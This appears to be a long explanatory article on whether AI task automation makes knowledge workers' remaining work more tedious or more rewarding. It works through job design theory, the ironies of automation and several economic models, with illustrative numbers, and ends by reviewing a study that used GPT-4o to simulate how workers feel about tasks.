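# Whether automating tasks makes the remaining knowledge work more tedious or more rewarding

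## What makes work tedious or rewarding

Task automation in knowledge work means software does some of the tasks in a job and a person does the rest. Knowledge work mostly produces information, such as code, designs, analyses or scientific papers. In the 2020s the software has increasingly been generative AI, models that produce text and code on request. Much of the public argument is about whether the jobs will survive. A narrower question is whether the remaining work becomes more tedious or more rewarding for the people who keep their jobs, and whether their job satisfaction, meaning their overall judgement of the job, goes up or down.

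A software engineer's week helps show why the answer is not obvious. Engineers write new features, design how the parts of a system should fit together, write tests (small programs that check whether the main program behaves), write documentation, and spend a good deal of time talking with colleagues. For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues interviewed twelve developers at Microsoft to draw up a list of sixteen such activities, and in mid-2024 asked 484 developers there about their last week. Meetings and other communication took about 12% of the time and coding new features about 11%, which is less than five hours each in a 40-hour week.

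If the engineer delegates the tests and documentation to AI, this saves some hours but adds the work of telling the AI what to test, reading what it wrote and fixing what is wrong. The freed time might go to design, a second project or more meetings. If AI also takes over most of the feature code, little of the old week remains except design, working with colleagues and checking.

### The promise and the fear

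Companies that sell AI say it will make work more rewarding. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said that AI would "remove the drudgery of work and unleash creativity", as Fortune (2023) reported. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in remarks carried by Storyboard18, a business news site, that the fun of programming lies in designing and solving problems, and that AI can take away the "grunt work". Google Cloud's *Making work more satisfying with generative AI* applies the same idea to insurance claims and customer service. The argument assumes that AI takes the tedious tasks and that the freed time goes to interesting ones. But AI might take tasks that people like, or employers might fill the freed time with more of the same tedious work.

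The concern that automation makes the remaining work tedious predates generative AI. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described chemical plants and aircraft cockpits where designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the human operator "an arbitrary collection of tasks". One of these was watching the machine in case it failed. Bainbridge called this kind of job "very boring but very responsible" and wrote that it gives the operator no chance to keep up the skills needed to handle a failure. Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Yet the operator can't ignore the automated task, because, according to *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), it becomes an extra and compulsory monitoring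 task.

Programmers have since developed the same worry independently. In *Castles In The Air*, a programmer with about fifty years of experience recalls wondering whether AI models would "have all the fun, leaving me to debug things when they messed up".

An engineer who checks AI-written code is only partly like a control room operator, because the code often needs correction and reading it takes much more thought than watching a dial. But as AI models make fewer mistakes, checking their code becomes more like the situation Bainbridge described.

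Bankins and Formosa (2023), in *The Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence (AI) For Meaningful Work*, distinguish "managing the machine" from "minding the machine". Managing covers training an AI system, explaining its output to others, handling exceptions and coordinating a whole process around it. Minding covers labelling data and verifying outputs one after another, usually in fragments. An engineer who delegates work to AI will probably do some of both in the same afternoon, and much of the disagreement over whether automation makes work more tedious or more rewarding is about the proportions.

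Whether work is rewarding also depends on the person doing it. Manrubia (2026) writes in *Oh my craft!* of having thought for years that crafting every detail was an essential part of the work, yet feeling more energised about building software than in a long while after months without writing a line of code. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The grief when AI writes most of the code* describes the same change as the sudden loss of a skill that took great effort to acquire. To explain why two programmers could react so differently to giving up the same task, one needs some account of what people get out of a job.

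### The job characteristics model

The standard account comes from two organisational psychologists. Hackman and Oldham (1974), in *The Job Diagnostic Survey*, built a questionnaire around a theory that became the job characteristics model. It starts from five features of a job. Skill variety, task identity and task significance make the work feel meaningful. Autonomy makes people feel responsible for how the work turns out, and feedback lets them know how it did turn out. When a person has all of these experiences (meaning, responsibility and knowledge of results), Hackman and Oldham expected high motivation, high satisfaction and good work, along with less absence and fewer resignations. They combined the five features into one score:

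*motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) ÷ 3 × autonomy × feedback*

A job that scores 5 out of 7 on everything gets 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Suppose AI removes the routine tasks and skill variety rises to the maximum of 7, while a new approval process cuts autonomy from 5 to 3. The gain in variety alone would raise the score to about 142, but with the loss of autonomy it falls to 85. In this model, because the scores are multiplied, more interesting tasks cannot easily make up for losing control over them. The formula is an assumption about how motivation works, and its exact numbers deserve little weight, but it shows why a promise about only the mix of tasks is incomplete.

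Automation could push each of the five features either way.

Skill variety is the range of activities and talents a job calls on. It rises if AI takes the repetitive parts and the engineer spends the saved time on design, debugging and learning, and falls if the job shrinks to supervision. *Automation, Algorithms, and Beyond* (Parker and Grote, 2020) cites nuclear plants and railways, where automation in some cases moved people from using their skills to passive monitoring. It also cites airline pilots, whose manual flying got worse for lack of practice.

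Task identity means doing a whole piece of work from beginning to end, with a visible result. An engineer who used to hand part of each feature to a specialist might now use AI for that part and take the feature from first sketch to release. AI can also reduce task identity, as in Bankins and Formosa's example of recruiters whose AI system shortlists the candidates. If nothing similarly significant replaces the shortlisting, the recruiters have lost a large part of the process.

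Task significance is the effect of the work on other people. AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, quickly did what some scientists had trained for years to do by experiment. Bankins and Formosa think these scientists could feel that their work matters more if they find another way to contribute to treating disease, since the field is now moving faster towards that goal. Otherwise they may well wonder what they contribute. Metro drivers faced a similar problem when automated trains replaced them and they moved into managing the system. They gained administrative responsibility, but passengers' safety no longer depended on them directly, and the work felt less significant overall.

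Autonomy is freedom in scheduling the work and choosing how to do it. An engineer gains autonomy when she can try several designs in an afternoon without asking anyone for help. Workers lose it when an algorithm assigns their tasks and they have no way to contest them. In a factory study that Parker and Grote cite, machine operators with the authority to fix problems themselves had higher well-being than operators who had to leave problems to specialists, and the machines performed better too. Shirangi and Pittinsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Job Design*, propose that autonomy drops at first, as firms centralise decisions around AI, and recovers later in firms that delegate decisions again. They offer this as theory, without data of their own. If they are right, studies of the early years could correctly find a loss and studies of the later years a gain.

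In the model, feedback means clear information from the work itself about how well one is doing it. AI can make feedback faster, for instance by pointing out a bug minutes after the engineer wrote it, but it can also make feedback less clear. Bainbridge noticed that an out-of-practice operator who takes over from an automatic system has trouble telling whether a bad reading comes from a faulty process or a clumsy correction. Similarly, an engineer whose program is half AI-written has trouble telling how much their own work contributed to its success or failure.

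Hackman and Oldham expected people who strongly value accomplishment and personal growth to thrive in a job that scores high on the five features, while others might find it stressful. The features also leave out most of the social side of work, which Oldham and Hackman later emphasized in *Not What It Was and Not What It Will Be* (2010). That omission matters for an engineer who now asks an AI model the questions they used to ask a colleague.

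Much also depends on local choices. Parker and Grote describe a classic study of two hospitals that introduced CT scanners. In one, the technologists who ran the machines gained influence, while in the other the radiologists kept the central role.

### Four outcomes that studies often blur

"Rewarding" can mean at least four things, and a change at work can improve one of them while it damages another.

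Task enjoyment is how pleasant a task is while a person does it. Researchers measure it by asking about particular moments, for example by having people recall the previous day episode by episode and rate how they felt during each one.

Intrinsic motivation is wanting to do a task for its own sake, apart from pay or results. In *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code* (2026), a programmer separates tasks where only the result matters from tasks worth doing for the process, such as a project started in order to learn a new language. Handing the first kind to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, is an easy decision, but handing over the second defeats the purpose. The "internal work motivation" scale in Hackman and Oldham's questionnaire measures something slightly different. Its sample item is "My opinion of myself goes up when I do this job well", and a person could agree with that about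 a task they would never choose.

Work is meaningful when the person doing it sees it as having purpose and worth, even if the tasks are unpleasant. Bankins and Formosa cite research on NASA in the 1960s, where staff could connect mopping a floor with putting a man on the moon.

Job satisfaction is a person's overall judgment of a job, including pay, security, colleagues and supervision, each of which Hackman and Oldham measured with separate questions. The mix of tasks seems to matter too. Kumar and colleagues asked developers how they would divide an ideal week and compared it with their actual week. Among the very satisfied, the sixteen activities came in a fairly similar order in both weeks (a rank correlation of 0.59, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). Among the very dissatisfied, the correlation was 0.10. However, only 8% of the developers who received the survey completed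 it, and a miserable week may change what a person calls ideal.

Suppose the engineer from the opening example now delegates tests, documentation and most feature code. Task enjoyment rises because the dreary hours are gone and the average hour is more pleasant. Intrinsic motivation for design has not changed, since the engineer still loves it and would do it unpaid. But the finished product no longer feels like the engineer's own, and the work has lost some of its meaning. Job satisfaction could rise or fall, depending on whether the engineer now works shorter hours or worries about redundancy. A study that measured only one of these outcomes could find that automation had made the work better or worse, depending on which one it measured.

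*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by Google DeepMind researchers of what happens to people without paid work, found that involuntary job loss often leaves day-to-day mood stable while satisfaction with life falls significantly. Losing a job is a far bigger change than losing a task, so the size of the effect does not carry over to task automation, but the finding shows that momentary feelings and overall judgements do not always change together.

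Reported satisfaction can also be misleading. Spencer (2022) argues in *Automation and Well-Being* that people adapt their preferences to bad conditions and make the most of a poor job. Workers who report contentment after automation may have better work, or they may have lowered their expectations.

### Flow, and why repetitive work can be enjoyable

Flow is deep absorption in a task, in which time passes unnoticed. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi named it in the 1970s, after asking rock climbers, chess players, surgeons and others what they felt when completely caught up in what they were doing. The conditions he emphasised were a clear goal, quick feedback, and a difficulty close to the limit of one's skill. People get bored when a task is much easier than that and anxious when it is much harder.

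Work can be rewarding without being varied. A programmer who spends an afternoon refactoring (tidying the structure of code without changing what it does) repeats much the same steps dozens of times, changing something, running the tests, seeing them pass and moving on. This work involves little skill variety, but it can still make for a very good afternoon. In the survey by Kumar and colleagues, developers who had spent more time on refactoring than they wanted tended to rate their week as more productive, although feeling productive is not the same as enjoying the work.

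Delegating work to AI changes these conditions in ways that are hard to predict. The goal may stay clear, but feedback comes in batches after a wait, and the difficulty shifts from making something to judging it. In *Castles In The Air*, the thrill of programming comes from planning something and "seeing it slowly become real". If AI makes it real in a few minutes, some people will get the thrill more often and others will miss the slowness. So an outsider who judges how dull or interesting tasks are by how repetitive they look will get some of them wrong.

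### What each kind of evidence can establish

Psychological theories such as Hackman and Oldham's, and economic models in which workers enjoy some tasks more than others, can predict the direction of an effect if their assumptions hold, but not its size. Ratings of individual tasks show what people like doing, but not how the job feels once AI has taken over some of it. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI can establish cause, but usually only for short tasks and over short periods. Workplace observation shows where freed time goes, but researchers often have to infer how people felt about it. Surveys reach the most people and ask them directly, but they have trouble separating cause from effect. For instance, *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) predicts that people in more varied jobs will use AI more because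 they have more uses for it. If so, a survey could find that AI users have more interesting jobs even if AI had not made those jobs more interesting. Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, adds that much of the research on work and meaning relies on unrepresentative samples and reads too much into simple correlations.

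## What theory predicts when part of a job is automated

Whether the engineer's week gets better depends on which tasks AI takes over, where the freed time goes and how the engineer feels about each task. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, combine these in one formula. They are economists at the Bank of Korea, and in their model workers care about what they can buy, about leisure, and about the fulfilment they get from their tasks. The fulfilment is

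*M = ω₁ℓ₁ + ω₂ℓ₂ + … + ωₙℓₙ*

where ω is how meaningful the worker finds a task and ℓ is the number of hours she spends on it. Ten hours on a task that she rates 7 add 70 to the total. Suh and Oh describe M as a time-weighted average, but the formula gives a sum, so one has to divide by the hours worked to get an average.

A hypothetical engineer works 40 hours a week and rates her tasks from 0 to 10. The figures in this and later examples are illustrative.

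| | Dull tasks (2) | Building (7) | Design (8) | Checking (4) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 12 h | 18 h | 10 h | 0 h | 5.75 |
| AI removes 10 dull hours; building and design grow | 2 h | 24 h | 14 h | 0 h | 7.1 |
| AI removes 12 building hours; checking and design grow | 12 h | 6 h | 14 h | 8 h | 5.25 |
| AI removes 10 dull hours; only checking grows | 2 h | 18 h | 10 h | 10 h | 6.25 |

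If AI takes most of the dull work and the engineer spends the freed time on building and design, the average rises from 5.75 to 7.1, much as the AI companies promise. If AI takes over two thirds of the building, the average drops to 5.25, because eight hours of checking outweigh four more hours of design, the work she likes best. If AI takes the dull work and all the freed time goes to checking, the average still rises to 6.25, because she likes checking more than the work it replaced, though she doesn't much enjoy it. So more checking doesn't necessarily make a job worse.

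Moving one hour from one task to another changes the total by the difference between the two ratings. So her average rises if the freed time goes to a task she rates higher than the one AI removed, and falls if it goes to one she rates lower. If she splits the freed time between tasks, the result depends on the mix. When AI removes 12 hours of building, she breaks even if three of those hours go to checking and nine to design, and her week is worse than before if checking takes more than three.

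The rule assumes a week of fixed length. If the engineer rests for the ten hours that AI saves on dull tasks, her average over the other 30 hours rises to 7, but the total M falls from 230 to 210 because even dull hours add a little. Suh and Oh count rest separately, as leisure, and most of the saved time went to leisure in their survey of Korean workers.

Their next equation describes how AI changes a single task. They call the quantity in it a time cost, but it rises when AI helps, so it is really an efficiency, the amount of work a person gets done per hour. AI raises this efficiency by some percentage, and the friction of prompting, verifying and coordinating then lowers it. An engineer who writes 10 tests an hour by hand might write 15 with AI before friction. If friction reduces that by three, she writes 12 and has freed time to spend. If it reduces that by six, she writes nine and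 would have been faster by hand.

All of this rests on the strong assumption that the ratings are fixed. Design might be an 8 when it takes ten hours a week and a 6 when it takes 30. Building might be less fun when AI has done the first draft, and experiments that compare work with and without AI test for such effects. Most of the theoretical disagreement about automation and the quality of work is about where the freed time goes or whether the ratings change.

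### Why the remaining work might get better

The main economic argument for optimism starts from the idea that many jobs are only as good as their weakest part. The economist Michael Kremer built a model on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply the model to a single worker's job. They multiply the quality of the tasks rather than adding it up, so bad work on one lowers the value of all the others.

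In the model that Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, a worker divides a fixed number of hours among several tasks, and the quality of each task is proportional to the hours it gets. A machine can take over a task and do it at a fixed quality. The worker then spreads the same hours over fewer tasks and does each of them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

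Suppose an engineer has 40 hours and four tasks, and ten hours on a task give it a quality of 1. Her output is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. When a machine takes over one task, each of the other three gets 13⅓ hours and a quality of 1.33, and together they multiply to 2.37. If the machine does its task as well as she did, output more than doubles. If it does it half as well, output still rises, to about 1.19. In general, when a machine takes over *k* tasks out of *n*, output goes up if

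*machine quality > the worker's old quality × ((n − k) ÷ n)^((n − k) ÷ k)*

which for one task out of four comes to 42% of the old quality. A fairly bad machine can therefore make the worker more valuable.

This could make the job more rewarding as well as more productive. *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by Gans, gives the example of a lawyer who can put more care into strategy once software handles document review. In the job characteristics model, the lawyer's remaining work becomes more significant because more of the result depends on it. Gans was responding to a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans interprets that 10% as the bottlenecks that determine how good the service is.

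The O-ring model doesn't include enjoyment. It implies only that the remaining tasks matter more and get more time. If the bottleneck in a software team is getting three departments to agree on what they want, the engineer will spend a lot more of her week doing that, and will be worth more to the firm while she does it.

The result also depends on the machine needing no time from the worker. In the four-task example, suppose that checking the machine's work takes the ten hours it saved. The other tasks then get ten hours each, as before, and output can't rise unless the machine does the task better than she did. The optimistic result therefore requires checking to be quick, and the models discussed later give reason to doubt that it is.

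Gans and Goldfarb also find that automating one task changes how much a firm gains from automating the others, so firms may do nothing for a while and then adopt several tools together. A commenter on Imas's essay described the consequence: "you will be more and more valuable - until suddenly, you're not." An engineer who expects this may enjoy the interesting part of the job less.

Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that how automation affects the remaining work depends on whether it takes the tasks that need the most expertise or the least. They start with two kinds of clerk whose routine tasks computers took over in the same decades. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, so their job became more expert. Stock and inventory clerks lost tasks such as checking goods against specifications and computing prices, and kept counting, weighing and stocking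 shelves, so their job became less expert.

In the model, workers differ in expertise, and each can do only tasks at or below their own level. A job is a bundle of tasks, and whoever holds it must be able to do all those that aren't automated. If automation removes the hardest task, more people qualify for the job, so employment rises and pay falls. If it removes easy tasks, the people who stay spend more of their time on the hard ones and are paid more, but fewer people can do the job.

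The clerks followed this pattern. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of American accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of inventory clerks grew from about 540,000 to 1.48 million, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. To test whether the pattern was general, Autor and Thompson compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They rated the expertise of each task by its vocabulary, assuming that rare words specific to one field, such as engineering or plumbing, indicate specialised knowledge. Across 303 occupations, pay rose where simple tasks disappeared and fell where expert tasks did. In an article from MIT Sloan, Thompson illustrates the loss of expert tasks with taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets used to set them apart.

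This suggests that the effect on an engineer depends on which of her tasks need the most expertise. If AI writes the routine tests and documentation, she becomes more like the accounting clerk. If it writes the difficult code and leaves her to fill in forms and attend meetings, she becomes more like the inventory clerk. She may also spend more time checking AI's work, and judging a subtle piece of code may take as much expertise as writing it. Her job could then stay just as expert and just as well paid while becoming less pleasant, because employers pay for scarce expertise even when the work is boring.

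Autor and Thompson's argument depends on the assumption that the remaining tasks must still go to people in the same occupation. They don't try to explain why tasks are bundled in the first place. In practice firms can redraw jobs, so the same automation can leave someone with a varied job or with one that consists of monitoring the AI. Gans's example is a radiologist who used to read images and consult with physicians, while separate technical staff handled quality assurance. Once AI reads the images, the hospital could broaden the radiologist's job by adding supervision of the model. Or it could keep a senior clinician for the consulting and hire a specialist to monitor the model.

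### Why it might get worse

In the automated plants Bainbridge described, nobody had planned the work left for people, which was to monitor the automatic system and step in when it failed (or call someone more experienced). Monitoring is dull, and stepping in gets harder because doing the easy parts of a task often prepares people for the difficult parts. An engineer who writes the simple code in a program learns how the program fits together, which helps her when a strange bug turns up. If AI wrote the simple code, she has to deal with the bug without that knowledge.

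Monitoring is also less suited to cheap, unskilled labour than it looks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), retelling Bainbridge, points out that a person with no skill in the work wouldn't know what to look for and would be useless in an emergency. The job therefore needs an expert but gives them little to do. In the fulfilment formula, most of the hours get a low rating and the few in between are very stressful.

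An unplanned job can still be a good one. A designer who ignores how people feel about tasks might leave them the best ones by accident, and some engineers who now spend their days on design think this happened to them. Bainbridge's gloomier conclusion depends on a machine that is reliable enough to run on its own for long stretches but not reliable enough to leave alone. The operator has plenty to do if the machine fails constantly, and the firm doesn't need an operator if it never fails. Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) suggests avoiding this problem by letting the division of tasks between person and machine change with the situation, instead of assigning each task permanently.

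Several writers have applied the argument to generative AI. *Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) draws on more than 30 years of research into human factors, the study of how people work with machines, to explain why some programmers got slower with Copilot, an AI coding assistant. *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities* (2025) does the same for designers who use AI tools, and argues that tools meant to simplify the human role may make it more complex and more critical. The closest match to the control room is in ufried's *AI and the ironies of automation*, where AI agents do white-collar work and a person watches and intervenes if something goes wrong. In Suh and Oh's terms, all three argue that the friction is larger than people expect.

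#### Chains of automated steps

The designers Bainbridge described left people the tasks that machines did badly. But *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to automate a task even when a person does it better.

One paper uses the example of a data scientist whose job has five steps: defining a business question, fetching the data, analysing it, drafting a report and presenting the findings. AI can do the analysis and the report as a chain, where the output of one step goes straight into the next and the data scientist checks only the final report. If she fetches the data by hand, she has to do that before the chain can start. If AI fetches it, the chain gets one step longer and she still checks only once. But a longer chain fails more often, and she may have to run it again.

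Suppose fetching the data by hand takes her 30 minutes. Having AI do only that step takes 28 minutes of prompting and checking per attempt and works 80% of the time, so it averages 35 minutes, longer than doing it by hand. Now suppose having AI do both the analysis and the report takes her 60 minutes per attempt and also works 80% of the time, for an average of 75 minutes. If she fetches the data by hand, the whole job averages 105 minutes. If AI does all three steps, an attempt still takes 60 minutes but works only 64% of the time, for an average of about 94 minutes. She saves about 11 minutes by giving AI a step that she does faster by hand.

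Her day changes by more than the 11 minutes saved. Before, she spent half an hour on hands-on work and an hour and a quarter on prompting and checking. Now she spends over an hour and a half prompting and checking, and does no hands-on work. If she liked digging through the data, the efficient choice has made her job worse.

Demirer and colleagues expect chains to form where the tasks that suit AI sit next to each other. For instance, a lecturer does the research, slides and examples before the class. A tutor does similar work between a student's questions, so there is less to hand over at once. By this logic, an engineer is more likely to keep a task she enjoys if it falls between two steps that need a person. When Demirer and colleagues compared occupations, they found that AI was more likely to do the same kind of step where it also did the neighbouring steps. However, they used a language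 model to put each occupation's steps in order, and any mistakes in that order would also make the neighbours wrong.

The effect depends entirely on the assumption that checking takes the same effort however long the chain is. This seems right for some work, such as a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. It is doubtful for a report, because someone who fetched the data would know that half the records from March are missing, but someone who reads only the finished report has no way to notice. If a responsible check means going back through every step, the advantage of the longer chain shrinks or disappears.

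In an earlier draft, *The Economic Impacts of Generative AI on the Structure of Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2025) wrote that with highly capable AI the human role shrinks to "asking and judging". They admitted that this sounds uninspiring but argued that it can be important and well paid, citing the music producer Rick Rubin, who says he has no technical ability and earns a great deal for his confident taste. Rubin is an unusual case, because most judging at work means deciding whether something is correct, which has little to do with taste.

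#### Cheaper carelessness

A job can also get worse while the worker keeps every task. In *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) reach this result by assuming that a firm can see whether work turned out well but not how hard the worker tried. They also assume that AI makes passable work much easier and excellent work only a little easier.

Suppose an engineer can either review AI-written code properly or skim it and pass it on. Careful work always produces working software, which is worth 80 to the firm, and skimming does so half the time. Before AI, the effort is equivalent to losing 30 if she works carefully and 10 if she works carelessly. Another job or unemployment would be worth 5 to her.

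To get careful work, the firm has to pay for success. Being careful raises the engineer's chance of success by 50 percentage points and takes 20 more in effort, so the payment must be at least 40. The firm keeps the other 40. After subtracting her effort of 30, the engineer is left with 10, twice the 5 she could get elsewhere. Economists call the extra 5 a rent. The firm would like to take it back by fining her when the software fails, but pay can't be negative in the model.

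AI now lowers the effort of careless work from 10 to 2, and the effort of careful work from 30 to 28. At the old pay the engineer is better off, but she would now rather skim because it takes so little effort. The gap between the two kinds of effort has grown from 20 to 26, so the firm would have to pay 52 for careful work and would keep only 28. It does better by paying a flat wage of 7, which covers her effort of 2 and leaves her the 5 she could get elsewhere. The software then works only half the time and is worth 40 on average, so the firm keeps 33. The engineer has gone from 10 to 5 and the firm from 40 to 33, even though AI made both kinds of work easier.

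Fahn and colleagues call a job good if it is well paid and the worker uses her judgement and takes responsibility for careful work, and bad if she follows a standard procedure to a passable level. They mean depth more than variety, which is close to what Hackman and Oldham meant by autonomy. A firm that foresaw all this might not want AI at all, but they point out that it often can't stop workers quietly using a chatbot, so it redesigns the job around that use. The result is worst where workers have few alternatives. A firm must pay workers with good alternatives well in any case, so it has little reason not to ask for careful work. Fahn and colleagues therefore think unemployment benefits can help preserve good jobs.

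Two of the model's assumptions deserve more scrutiny than the others. The first is that AI helps careless work more than careful work. Fahn and colleagues cite studies consistent with this, in which AI mostly helped weaker workers reach an acceptable standard. But if AI also made it much easier to check code thoroughly, the gap in effort between the two would narrow and the same model would favour good jobs. The second is that workers find careful work purely a burden. An engineer who takes pride in her code doesn't need a bonus to read it properly. The gap in effort is already small for her, so a firm that moved her to a flat wage and a standard procedure would lose care that it was getting for very little extra pay. The model therefore best fits people who were least attached to their work, though a firm that can't tell them from the others may redesign the job for everyone.

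### When people like the task

Engineers often care whether they enjoy their work, and will work unpaid on a tool they enjoy. Gans (2026), in *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation*, studies how a firm responds and finds that enjoyment can itself be a reason to automate.

The job is again an O-ring job, where the qualities of the tasks multiply. The firm can either pay a set price for a bundle that fixes the hours on each task, or pay for a minimum number of hours on each task and let the worker add more. Gans shows that where both contracts can produce the same division of time, the firm's wage bill is the same, so the extra hours the worker chooses to add don't save the firm money.

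The contracts differ in what they can prevent, and one that sets only a minimum can't stop anyone from doing more. Suppose the firm wants ten hours of building a week and the engineer chooses to do 18. Lowering the paid minimum to ten changes nothing, because she'll do the other eight for pleasure. In an O-ring job, those extra hours may leave too little time for another essential task. The firm can't hold her to ten hours, but it can take the building away from her entirely by giving it to AI. Gans calls this the containment motive, and it adds to the ordinary reasons to automate, such as the machine being cheaper. It gives firms a reason to automate exactly the tasks with the highest ratings in the fulfilment formula.

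How much this matters for knowledge workers depends on their contracts. In the model, the problem goes away if a contract can set a salary for specified hours on each task. Most engineers and researchers are salaried, but few have contracts that limit the weekly hours they spend improving a favourite tool, so they may be closer to the worker with a paid minimum. However, managers have cheaper ways to contain a hobby than buying a machine to do it, such as setting deadlines or asking workers to spend less time on it.

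The model also explains why researchers can learn so little about this from payroll data. Two engineers with the same pay, paid hours and automated tasks can still work different total hours on a different mix of tasks.

Gans's other model, in *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026), assumes that people value both producing something useful and making a difference through their own performance. If a machine could do the task just as well, the product is as useful as before, but the worker's performance makes less difference, even if the firm never uses the machine.

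In the fulfilment formula, this lowers a rating. If the engineer's rating for building falls from 7 to 5 because AI could now do it, her average drops from 5.75 to 4.85 even though her hours stay the same. The same fall can also undo most of a gain. In the best case from the table, where AI took the dull work and she spent 24 hours building, it would lower her average from 7.1 to 5.9.

Who bears the loss depends on wages. If wages adjust, the firm has to pay more to fill a job that people now find less meaningful. Say the engineer's work is worth 100 to the firm and she is paid 60, so the firm keeps 40. A machine would leave it 35, so at that wage it keeps the engineer. But once the machine exists, she or her successor wants 70 because the job has become less meaningful. That leaves the firm 30, so it switches to the machine. If wages don't adjust, the people already in the job bear the loss,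 up to the point where they would rather leave.

A company selling AI can therefore profit when its invention makes work less meaningful, because the fee it can charge depends on what the human alternative costs, and the loss of meaning makes that alternative more expensive. Gans concludes that such an invention can be profitable even when it leaves people worse off overall, and that developers may be drawn to the more meaningful, lower-paid tasks. In an earlier version of the paper, Gans separated a machine's quality from its public visibility. Higher quality at least improves output, but a widely seen demonstration can make people feel less needed without improving output.

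The argument works only if people care about being hard to replace, and it is unclear how many do. Most engineers have always known that a colleague could do their task, and many enjoy it anyway. Chess players kept playing after computers started to beat them. Someone who loves the process of programming might lose nothing, but a scientist who works because nobody else would find the answer could lose a lot. For people who care about being hard to replace, the model predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

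### Why pay does not settle the matter

In these models, a raise after automation doesn't necessarily mean the work has improved. Pay can rise because the remaining work needs more expertise, as in Autor and Thompson, or because the work has lost some of its meaning and people want compensation, as in Gans. In Fahn and colleagues' model, pay can rise because carelessness has become more tempting and the firm still wants careful work. An engineer who got a 10% raise after her team adopted AI could be in any of these situations, and only the first suggests a more interesting job.

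In *The Decline of Drudgery and the Paradox of Hard Work*, Epstein and Kimball define job utility as the pleasures of working minus its burdens, apart from the pay. They use it to explain why working hours may not fall as countries get richer. Higher wages give people a reason to work longer, because each hour buys more, and a reason to take more time off, because they are richer. If the second effect is stronger, hours should fall, but they can stay roughly the same if jobs have become more pleasant in the meantime.

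People's choice of hours gives a rough way to judge how much they value pleasant work. If better working conditions persuaded them to keep working hours they would otherwise have cut, the improvement must have mattered a lot to them. Epstein and Kimball use this reasoning to derive an equation for that value, and find that changes in job utility large enough to noticeably affect hours tend to have large effects on welfare too. The welfare gains can be substantial even compared with those from ordinary technological progress.

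The equation depends on people being able to choose their hours, which many salaried engineers can't do from one week to the next. It also describes slow changes across a whole economy, and it applies equally to changes for the worse. If AI makes work duller, the loss could be large compared with what people gain from higher productivity, and it would not show up in their wages.

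## Whether AI takes over dull tasks or enjoyable ones

The hypothetical engineer's job improved when AI took the dull tasks and got worse when it took the building. To find out which is happening in real jobs, researchers have studied which tasks AI could do and which tasks people would choose to hand over. Research on the first question suggests that AI can do enjoyable tasks at least as easily as dull ones, while research on the second finds that people would rather hand over the tasks they like least. Both can be true because workers often don't get to choose which tasks AI takes.

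### Which tasks AI could do

AI exposure is economists' estimate of how far AI could do a task or speed it up. It does not measure whether people use AI for the task, so a task can have a very high exposure score while everybody still does it by hand.

Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, compared how workers feel about tasks that are more and less exposed to AI. They took the tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, which splits every job into one-line statements, such as formulating basic layout designs for an art director. They used an index that matches AI patents to these statements, and counted the top quarter as exposed. A patent shows that somebody thought an invention worth protecting, but not that it works well or that any employer has bought it.

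They then recruited 202 American workers through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. The workers rated 171 tasks that they knew well on 33 items, such as whether the task feels pointless, calls for new ideas or helps build relationships. Because 171 tasks can't represent a whole economy, Ranjit and colleagues also told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to answer as a worker in each occupation would. That gave them ratings for 10,131 tasks. Their main analysis uses these simulated ratings to compare 3,179 exposed tasks with 2,349 less exposed ones.

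The exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom in how to do the work, and lower on four items about other people, such as noticing emotions and meeting in person. The exposed tasks with the most creativity, happiness and freedom were concentrated in fields including the arts, engineering, computing and science. The other 26 items showed no difference large enough to count, including all five about whether a task is pointless. So the study gives no sign that pointless tasks are more or less exposed to AI than other tasks.

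The differences may also be small. Ranjit and colleagues counted any difference above a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, though they report that gaps within single sectors are often much larger. Many dull tasks are exposed to AI, and many pleasant ones are not.

The simulated ratings are a bigger worry. GPT-4o has never done the tasks it rated, and it had only the occupation and a one-line description to go on. Its ratings differed from a human's by about 1.1 points on average, close to the difference of about 1.0 between two humans. But when people disagree that much, a rater can do nearly as well as a person without knowing much about the task.

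Ranjit and colleagues found that adding GPT-4o's ratings to the human ones raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.63 to 0.74. When they shuffled GPT-4o's ratings, so that each task got a rating meant for another, agreement still rose by 0.08. Nearly three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the model's ratings being steady, and only the rest from their fitting the task. The rest is statistically significant, as Ranjit and colleagues emphasise, but it is a weak basis for 10,000 simulated opinions.

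The simulated workers also gave more positive and more similar answers than the real ones. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much a task helps a person flourish, GPT-4o rated running a new employee's orientation 3.5, while the people who do it rated it 1.7.

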